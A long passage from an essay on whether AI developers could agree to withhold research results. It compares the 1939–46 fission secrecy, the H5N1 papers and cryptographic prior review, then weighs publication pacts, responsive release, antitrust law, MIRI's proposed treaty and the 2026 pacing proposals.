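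On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris could do the same experiments. He explained that some physicists in New York were worried about bombs, and that he would cable if they agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

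The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay them. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible.

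Szilard and his friends then came close to an international agreement. On 31 March one of them, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with the plan although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that physicists could hide important results from military experts.

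Joliot-Curie refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and his team could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were promoting it. The team might also struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power if others published first. Copies of the manuscripts would probably reach Germany anyway.

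The immediate reason the team gave was a press release about the Washington group's work, which made it look as though the Americans were already making their results public. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, names a letter in the *Physical Review* as the reason, but the French cable refers to the press release. The Washington group had found a different and harmless kind of neutron.

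On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, it led physicists in Germany to write to two government departments and a physicist in Britain to warn his government. In the history of fission, this is the clearest case of a published result setting off rival programmes. Szilard's campaign had delayed Columbia's papers by only a few weeks.

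### Breit's committee, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked a government committee to help. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up papers that might have established their reputations. The committee did nothing, and an admiral who attended one meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

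Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and tried to persuade his colleagues, one at a time, to withhold theirs. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way.

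Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee under the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. When editors were unsure about a paper, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other members and told the editor their decision. The subcommittee released harmless papers and showed sensitive ones to a limited number of scientists. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

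The arrangement was voluntary and spread quickly. The wider committee covered every field of defence-related research and had secured the cooperation of 237 journals within a year, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*. In the American Institute of Physics interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled that he described his subcommittee as dealing with isotopes because he didn't want to mention uranium. He also recalled leaving Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

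*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reproduces correspondence from March 1946, when John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, sent 18 withheld letters and articles to the printer. Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan later shared a Nobel Prize for this work, so the five-year delay did their reputations little harm. Tate asked for advice only once the papers were on their way to print. One adviser thought that waiting longer would harm research. Another told him that authors and editors had no legal duty to consult anyone, but that it would be prudent to do so.

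### Why did the committee hold?

The promise of credit can't be the whole explanation, because the 1939 plan also let authors establish their priority. A more important difference is that the 1939 plan needed the agreement of every capable laboratory in several countries, so one refusal was enough to end it. In 1940 the French and British were already withholding their results, and an American who wanted to publish needed an editor's approval, because nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office.

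Breit's request also came from a more respected source than the 1939 plan, because the National Research Council backed him. Weart suggests that the French would have found that plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

Control of publication took effect only after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway, according to a history from NIST, the US standards agency. German troops were defeating France when Breit wrote to editors. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a leading laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

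On 15 June 1940, before the system was working properly, the *Physical Review* published an important letter by McMillan and Philip Abelson. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They were studying new elements and hadn't seen the connection with fission, so they weren't defying anyone. An editor could let the sample paper through in the same way.

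### Did secrecy slow the German project?

The strongest claim for the benefits of secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite was a convenient candidate. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked him to.

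In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured a much higher figure for graphite's neutron absorption. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Weart argued that publishing the American figure might have led the Germans to take a different approach and conceivably changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes the German decision to Bothe's error. The decision left the project dependent on supplies from Norway, which Allied bombing and commando raids kept interrupting.

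Later research has considerably weakened this argument. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The table gives the absorption figures in millibarns, a unit that measures how readily an atom captures a neutron.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bothe's German graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 |
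| The graphite in Fermi's first working reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe's estimate | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, Fermi's 1940 estimate | 3.0 | 3.2 |

One of Bothe's colleagues had calculated that a chain reaction couldn't work above 7.8. So Bothe was wrong about pure carbon but roughly right that German graphite was useless for a reactor, because it contained too much boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. The Americans succeeded because they found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and a manufacturer turned it into graphite under the highest wartime priority. Germany had no comparable coke and needed the coke it did have to make steel.

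The Germans would also have learned little from Fermi's figure. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had predicted the same value of 3.0 in 1939. Another German physicist found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, and by February 1942 the army knew about the impurities but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. A published American measurement might have prompted an earlier search for cleaner material, but imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi had a result to publish.

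Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, also conclude that Germany was right to choose heavy water. They report that German scientists did get a useful clue from McMillan and Abelson's letter. One of Heisenberg's closest collaborators had been thinking of making a bomb from neptunium, and the letter corrected this idea and pointed towards plutonium. Yet Germany never started a bomb programme. Popp and colleagues think an aggressive project begun by about mid-1940 might have produced a few plutonium bombs, but Germany spent only about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

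A lack of materials, money and a decision to build a bomb therefore seems to have held Germany back more than a lack of American papers did. Cottier similarly found that getting computing power and experienced engineers was a bigger obstacle to imitating GPT-3 than getting access to ideas. The physicists of 1940 couldn't have known this about Germany, and withholding the papers was a precaution with few drawbacks. But because Germany wasn't a determined rival, its case is weak evidence that withholding a result would stop one.

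### What the silence gave away

Secrecy may also have alerted the Soviet Union. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes undergoes fission without neutrons to trigger it. Two years later Flerov looked in the journals for foreign responses, found none, and noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

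Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project, later recalled that the lack of any American response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets. His remark comes to us indirectly, from the blog of a bookseller, JF Ptak Science Books, which quotes a book in which the American physicist Herbert York recorded it. The inference is still plausible and would have been easy to make, since TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice.

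Flerov's letter was at most one reason for the Soviet programme, because spies had already sent Moscow details of British bomb research in 1941. Missing papers can reveal only that someone thinks the subject is important, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, and not how to build a reactor. A group that has always kept its methods private probably reveals less than one that suddenly stops publishing.

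### Bird flu, 2011–2013

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta that September, before any security review. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

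The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine both papers. The board has up to 25 members and can only give advice. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. In February a World Health Organization meeting of mostly flu specialists favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. One difficulty with withholding details was that nobody had a practical way to get them to the health researchers who needed them.

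The board changed its mind in March after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their findings, which made the viruses look less dangerous, and the US government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The pause on experiments lasted until 23 January 2013, when 40 researchers announced its end in the same two journals. Anyone could therefore read both methods for seven months while the researchers who had signed the statement refrained from using them. Wasil and colleagues mistakenly place publication after the end of the moratorium, which would suggest that the papers waited for the new safety standards to be settled.

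The redaction therefore delayed the full results by about six months, while the pause lasted six times as long as planned. Wasil and colleagues say the episode gave researchers and governments time to write new safety standards, which seems right about the pause. The pause probably held because few laboratories could do the experiments safely, and most depended on public money. The researchers also had an interest in showing that they could regulate themselves.

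Redaction failed partly because the details of the mutations that might help a terrorist would also help health officials spot a dangerous strain in birds. Safety researchers would lose much less if the sample paper left out the training change.

Redaction has worked better when a single team controlled the details and few other people needed them. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new and highly lethal nerve toxin. The scientists left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but shared it with colleagues who could help develop an antitoxin.

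### Prior review in cryptography

In cryptography, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and academic researchers disagreed about whether publishing was dangerous. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, feared that published research would help other governments hide their messages, while academic cryptographers wanted strong codes for banks and ordinary people. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its conferences might break the law on arms exports, and many researchers took this as a threat.

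The NSA then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Authors would be free to ignore the agency's advice, and the proposal never became a legal requirement. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented and argued that the restraints were unnecessary.

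One person could easily defeat such a review, as happened in 1989. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new codes by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of government business, agreed. But someone who had received the paper for review gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet forum.

Even if a secret result never leaks, others may discover it independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a method for exchanging coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently discovered essentially the same method in 1977. GCHQ's secrecy delayed public knowledge of the method by about four years, and after that it mostly hid who had found the method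 first.

### How AI differs

The table compares the attempts, with the bird flu papers and the bird flu experiments on separate rows because researchers handled them so differently.

| | Who had to cooperate? | Did they agree on the danger? | Who could defect? | What did it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A handful of laboratories in several countries | No; Fermi, Bohr and the Paris group doubted that a bomb was near | Any laboratory | A few weeks |
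| Fission, 1940–46 | American authors and editors | Mostly, once Germany was winning the war | An author with a willing editor | Up to five years, with little proven effect on Germany |
| Bird flu papers | Two teams and two journals | No; the board itself split over one paper | Either team or journal | About six months |
| Bird flu experiments | 39 researchers | Enough to pause, but not to stop for good | Any suitably equipped laboratory | A year |
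| Cryptography from 1981 | American authors and the NSA | No | Any author, or anyone with a copy | Little that outsiders can see |

AI research involves far more people than any of these. By October 1939 physicists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission, whereas NeurIPS alone received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020. AI researchers also often post papers in public repositories, so they don't need an editor's permission to publish. Breit's committee could work through journals because a physicist in 1940 had no other quick way to reach the whole field.

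Governments can also control materials more easily than methods. A physicist who knew how to build a reactor still needed tonnes of uranium and graphite. A developer who wants to use the training change described in the sample paper also needs expensive computers, but the large companies already have them.

Commercial interest was a minor obstacle in 1939, when the Paris group hoped to develop nuclear power but had nothing to sell. An AI company, by contrast, can use a cheaper training method in its next product. It may be willing to keep the method from competitors, but it has little reason not to use the method itself. Breit's committee kept papers from Germany while passing them to American scientists who could build on them, and those scientists went on to build the bomb. The committee never tried to slow nuclear research in general. Developers who wanted to slow AI as a whole would have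 to withhold results from each other or agree not to use them, which would be much harder.

The physicists also shared an enemy. Lawrence accepted censorship because he felt the country was practically at war, and Fermi had fled Fascist Italy. AI developers mostly compete with each other, and they disagree about whether faster progress is dangerous. Physicists could expect their secrecy to end with the war, and Tate sent the withheld papers to the printer about six months after Japan surrendered. Developers who withhold a training method for fear of speeding up AI progress have no comparable event to wait for.

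## Could AI developers keep an agreement not to publish?

No AI developers seem to have announced an agreement to withhold a class of research results from publication. A secret agreement could exist, but the public record contains only informal norms among safety researchers and several 2026 proposals for companies to slow AI development together.

AI companies mostly cooperate by sharing information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. Few details of the arrangement are public, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also worked together to stop Chinese rivals copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (Semafor, 2026).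 That work helps each company protect its own secrets and doesn't require any of them to withhold a paper.

### Informal norms

One appeal to AI safety researchers is to stop publishing ideas and results about AI, and to discuss them only in private with colleagues they trust. It is based on the view that safety is a race between people trying to make very capable AI safe and a larger, richer group trying to build it. On this view, a paper that helps both groups can do harm even if it is good safety research. It is no excuse that a result is minor or already public, because drawing more attention to it still helps the larger group a little.

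The appeal concedes that researchers have no private channel for sharing such work, and suggests that they keep their ideas to themselves until one exists. It also accepts that silence would make safety research harder. Its case depends on the claim that almost any published insight helps capability research more than safety research, which Christiano and others dispute. A bigger problem is that only the people it persuades will follow it. Those people are mostly worried about AI already, and their papers are a small part of what capability researchers read.

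Under a more modest norm, people would not pass on anything a colleague considers hazardous, even if they think the colleague is wrong. Safety researchers disagree about which ideas matter, and nobody knows who is right. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, the dangerous ideas will get out too, because most people won't recognise them. Researchers who expect this will confide only in people who already agree with them.

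Taken literally, this norm would let anyone forbid all discussion of a topic, even birds, by declaring it hazardous. It therefore exempts anything a person already knew or later discovers independently. With this exemption, telling someone a secret shouldn't make them more likely to spread it. But a hint can steer the listener towards a discovery that feels independent, and the norm doesn't stop them from using the idea. The norm also discourages people from publicly refuting a mistaken idea, so it could add to the lack of feedback that Beren described.

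### One optimistic team is enough

Both norms are meant to address the unilateralist's curse, a problem named by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. Suppose several teams hold the same result, and each estimates the net benefit of publishing it. Some will estimate too high and others too low. If any team can publish alone, the team with the highest estimate decides for all of them, even if every team means well and most judge correctly.

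Suppose ten teams hold a result that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%. To keep that chance below 10%, each team's own chance would have to be about 1% or less.

If the ten teams voted instead, and published only if at least six were in favour, the chance of release would fall to about one in 7,000. This assumes that the teams judge independently and that those outvoted accept the result. Teams that read the same arguments will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less reliable.

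Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position talk and decide together, or defer to the group. But a team with a secret result first has to find out who else has it, and asking would give other labs a hint.

### Why a team would break its promise

Teams that agree about the danger still have reasons to publish. The first team to publish gets the credit, which helps it hire researchers and raise money. The table uses invented numbers for two teams that hold the same result. A team gains four points in credit, hiring and funding if it publishes alone, and two if both publish. If one or both publish, each team loses three points because AI development speeds up. Each cell gives Team A's total, then Team B's.

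| Illustration only | Team B withholds | Team B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A withholds** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **Team A publishes** | 1, −3 | −1, −1 |

Each team does better by publishing, whatever the other does, so both publish and end up with −1, although both would have preferred 0. A penalty of more than two points for publishing would make withholding the better choice. For a team that doesn't think faster AI progress is harmful, the penalty would have to be more than four.

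An agreement could start as a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes this for a work stoppage. Researchers would pledge to stop capability work for some months once a minimum number at every leading lab had signed, and their names would stay confidential until then. A pledge not to publish could work the same way, and signers would give up less, since they wouldn't have to walk out or risk losing a work visa.

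A conditional pledge spares developers from having to go first, but they may still be tempted to break it later. In the table, a team that has seen its rival sign still gains a point by publishing. Developers also have to believe that their rivals will comply. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause large training runs for six months. No lab did. Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

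### Credit without publication

Responsive release is meant to remove the reward for publishing first. A team writes its paper but publishes it only after another team publishes the same finding or a set time has passed. To prove the paper's date, the team can post a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Nobody can work out the paper from the hash, but once the paper is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Szilard's and Breit's plans protected authors in a similar way, by recording when journals received their papers.

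Suppose readers in the table's example gave the stored paper as much credit as the one that appeared first. A team that broke the agreement would get two points of credit instead of four and end up with −1. The team that waited would also get −1, because it could release its own paper immediately. Neither team would gain by publishing first, and both would do best by waiting.

Readers probably wouldn't give fair credit to a stored paper released after another paper on the same result. People tend to cite the paper they saw first, and one that appears a week later with an older date looks like an afterthought. A stored paper also doesn't help a doctoral student who needs a job this year. A private reference from someone who has read the paper might help, but each such reader could leak the result.

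A team might also store dozens of untested guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. To prevent this, an independent custodian could limit the number of deposits, or publish every deposit when its term expired. Someone would have to decide what counts as the same finding. If a rival published a method that saved 5%, a team eager for credit might claim that this allowed it to release a related method that saved 20%.

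Releasing delayed results can also cause some of the acceleration that the delay was meant to prevent. A developer who doubts a result reported in one paper is more likely to believe it when a second, independent paper reports it too. If eight teams had withheld the same result, one team's publication could prompt the others to publish, making eight sets of experiments and training settings public within days.

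### The terms

An agreement needs to define what it bans. It could ban a subject, such as methods for training large models, but that would include a lot of harmless work. A narrower agreement could ban only methods with a certain effect, such as cutting training computation by at least 10%. If the threshold were too high, developers could still publish smaller savings that add up to a large one. Five savings of 20% together make training about three times as efficient (1.25^5 = 3.05), which is a year's progress on a common estimate. The signatories would also have to agree on the size of model used to measure a saving.

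An agreement that listed banned topics in detail would show outsiders what the signatories consider valuable. Conjecture recognised this risk when it treated its own interest in a technique as a secret. A vague definition of what is banned would reveal less but would cause more disputes.

Someone then has to settle those disputes, and usually has to see the result to do so. An arbiter employed by one signatory could share the other signatories' methods with their employer. Outside experts would be safer, although each one is another person who could leak the result. The arbiters would also need the power to update the definition, since a list written today wouldn't cover a new way of building AI.

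A penalty can't make a published paper secret again, so it has to deter people beforehand. A contract could impose a fine, or the group could expel anyone who breaks the agreement. Expulsion would deter members most if they privately exchanged useful results, such as safety findings they had also decided not to publish. Neither penalty works against someone who leaks a paper anonymously, as happened with Merkle's.

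Finally, the agreement needs an end date, or a condition for ending it such as an agreed advance in safety. If members withheld ten methods that each cut the computation needed for training by 20%, and the methods could be combined, publishing them all on the same day would let anyone train a model with about a ninth of the computation (0.8^10 = 0.11). Releasing results one at a time, or each one after a fixed number of years, would avoid that sudden drop.

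### Whom would the agreement slow?

A signatory that publishes a banned method is easy to catch because anyone can read the paper, but one that only uses the method in its own training leaves almost no public trace. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws a comparison with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. An agreement not to publish would similarly restrict what others can see, but not how developers use the method privately.

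Each signatory could therefore keep using its own results and would lose access only to those that other signatories had found and it hadn't. Suppose five companies each discover a different 20% saving in a year, and the savings can be combined. If all five publish, every company trains about three times as efficiently. If none publishes, each gains only a factor of 1.25. In this case the agreement slows even its signatories, though it would slow none of them if all five had found the same saving.

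Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so signing might change little for them. An agreement would do more to slow non-signatories that rely on published research, including universities, smaller companies and makers of open-weight models. They could keep publishing among themselves, but they would lose the signatories' papers.

Whether that helps depends on what the leaders do with a longer lead. Bostrom worried that openness would leave the front-runner no time to add safety measures, and an agreement might provide that time. But a company could keep its promise not to publish without spending the extra time on safety, and its competitors could reasonably see the agreement as a way of keeping them behind.

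### Would it be legal?

In the United States, an agreement between competing AI companies not to publish could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among these.

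Felstead applied these rules to a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for a coordinated pause. Under their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it. Other developers stop work on similar models, and none of them publishes related research. Felstead considered four versions:

| How developers pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
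|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract with each other | High; courts could treat it as a limit on output |
| Each signs with the same outside auditor | Lower than with a direct contract, but still present |
| A law requires the pause | None |

An agreement that only bars publishing is harder to classify. It wouldn't stop anyone from building or selling a model, so the companies could argue that it doesn't limit output. But it would keep useful methods from smaller competitors, who could accuse the leading companies of conspiring to slow innovation. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects agreements on the pace of development to face that charge. If signatories also promised not to use the withheld methods, the agreement would slow AI much more and look much more like a limit on output.

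Felstead points out a similar difficulty with pauses, which is that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make an agreement work also prove to a court that competitors made one. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers might not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

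Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" of antitrust rules for some conversations about safety, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

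Several current and former officials agree that existing law allows safety cooperation, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, alluded to a 2014 government statement that companies can generally share technical information about cyber threats. But that statement concerns sharing information rather than withholding it, and it doesn't clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

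Independent safety groups that don't sell AI would probably face much less legal risk if they made an agreement among themselves. They would also have less to withhold.

### MIRI's proposed treaty

Governments could avoid the antitrust problem by writing the restrictions into law. In November 2025 MIRI published the most detailed proposal of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much more capable than people, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban large training runs and monitor medium-sized ones.

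Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year, a limit on computing power alone soon stops working, because developers can do more each year without exceeding it. Eventually an ordinary home computer might be enough to reach that ability. A single discovery could also greatly reduce the computation needed, with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

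The draft supplies most of the terms that a voluntary agreement would need. It restricts training improvements that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation required. It also covers more efficient AI chips and ways to train models outside monitored facilities. An international body would sort restricted research into a controlled class, which governments would monitor, and a banned class. Nobody could do, publish, teach or fund banned research. Each country would set penalties and create a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

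The treaty covers private use as well as publication. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. This is more practical than looking for banned methods, because an inspector can't recognise a technique nobody has disclosed. Officials would also interview researchers, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so they think governments could monitor a significant share of the most important people. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

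The restrictions would end once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting them include several years of success on safety problems and broad agreement that the methods work. These conditions are more relevant than a fixed date, but it is easier to dispute whether they have been met.

Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946 US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing training methods would raise the same question for many more people. Scher and colleagues concede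 that governments currently lack the political will for the treaty they propose.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that they asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem in the payoff table. Some signatories had doubts, including a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but still preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

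On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

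None of the three steps is a promise to withhold papers. In November 2026, Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy relies partly on other companies adopting safety methods after they are published. An agreement that withheld too many safety papers would interfere with this strategy.

Later that month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should measure progress by comparing how well their models predict text after initial training. He disclosed scores that OpenAI had tracked privately by testing models on its internal code. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, which began solving open problems in mathematics, scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further unfamiliar abilities to appear at around 0.68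 to 0.70.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Reuters noted that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

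### Revealing progress while hiding methods

Common limits require developers to reveal how capable their models are. This is compatible in principle with an agreement not to publish, because a model's score doesn't reveal how it was trained. A limit on scores could also address the private use of secret methods, which an agreement not to publish doesn't prevent, because a model improved by such a method would score higher. A limit on computation alone wouldn't address this, since a more efficient method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation.

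The score would miss other improvements. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't capture the large gains from training models to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that scores are hard to compare between companies that use different data and split text into different units. In one early comparison, Microsoft tested its own model on OpenAI's dataset and reported a score of 0.819, according to *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), a Japanese news summary from HeadTopics.

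A score can also help competitors without revealing a method. OpenAI's figures improved steeply in 2026, so other developers could see that large gains in this stage of training were still possible. After GPT-3, Google and DeepMind seem to have needed that sort of evidence more than technical details. OpenAI admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but decided that shared safety measures were worth that disadvantage.

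Verifying an agreement creates a more serious conflict, because someone has to look inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

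The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and preventing an evaluator at one lab from working at another at the same time. These measures would make leaks less likely but would also make it harder to compare what two companies were doing. An arbiter for an agreement not to publish would face the same restrictions, since the companies would be asking the arbiter to examine their most valuable methods.

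### The sample paper under an agreement

Suppose ten teams, including the safety group, have discovered the training change described in the sample paper, and five of them have signed an agreement not to publish any method that saves at least 10% of training computation. The safety group reports the 20% saving to the arbiter, publishes its account of how the model stores information, and deposits a dated copy of the full paper.

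If the other five teams each have an independent 10% chance of publishing the change, the chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Without the agreement it would be 65%, so the agreement prevents publication in about a quarter of cases. In the earlier example, withholding this result for six months had an expected gain of about three days, so the agreement would contribute less than one day. Even this estimate is too high, because any large company among the ten teams can already use the change in its own models.

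The agreement mainly affects developers that haven't found the change themselves, many of which are the mid-sized companies that would have gained most from the paper. It would have a larger effect if it covered many such results over several years and most of the teams able to find them had signed.

Under MIRI's treaty, the group would report the change through the secure channel, and the international body would decide whether to ban it. The draft's wording may not cover the change, since a 20% saving might not "dramatically reduce" the computation required. But the accompanying notes say that the ban needs to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. If the body followed the notes, it would ban the change, and inspectors would stop companies from using it in monitored training runs. The group could still publish its account of storage if the body was satisfied that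 nobody could work out the training change from it.

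## What does withholding research cost safety work and public oversight?

When an organisation withholds a paper, safety researchers elsewhere can't build on it or check it, and governments and the public know less about what AI companies are building. The organisation's own staff also lose feedback, as Beren described. Outsiders have no say in the decision and often don't know about it.

### What outsiders lose

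A safety researcher who can't read a result has to work without it or spend time rediscovering it. Suppose the sample paper's account of how a model stores information would save each of eight outside groups two months. Withholding the whole paper could then add 16 months to their combined work, while withholding only the training change would add almost none.

Errors also last longer when fewer people can look for them. If each team that tries a new safety method has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in it, ten teams have an 89% chance of finding it between them (1 − 0.8^10). Two teams inside one company have a 36% chance, and probably less in practice, because colleagues tend to overlook the same things.

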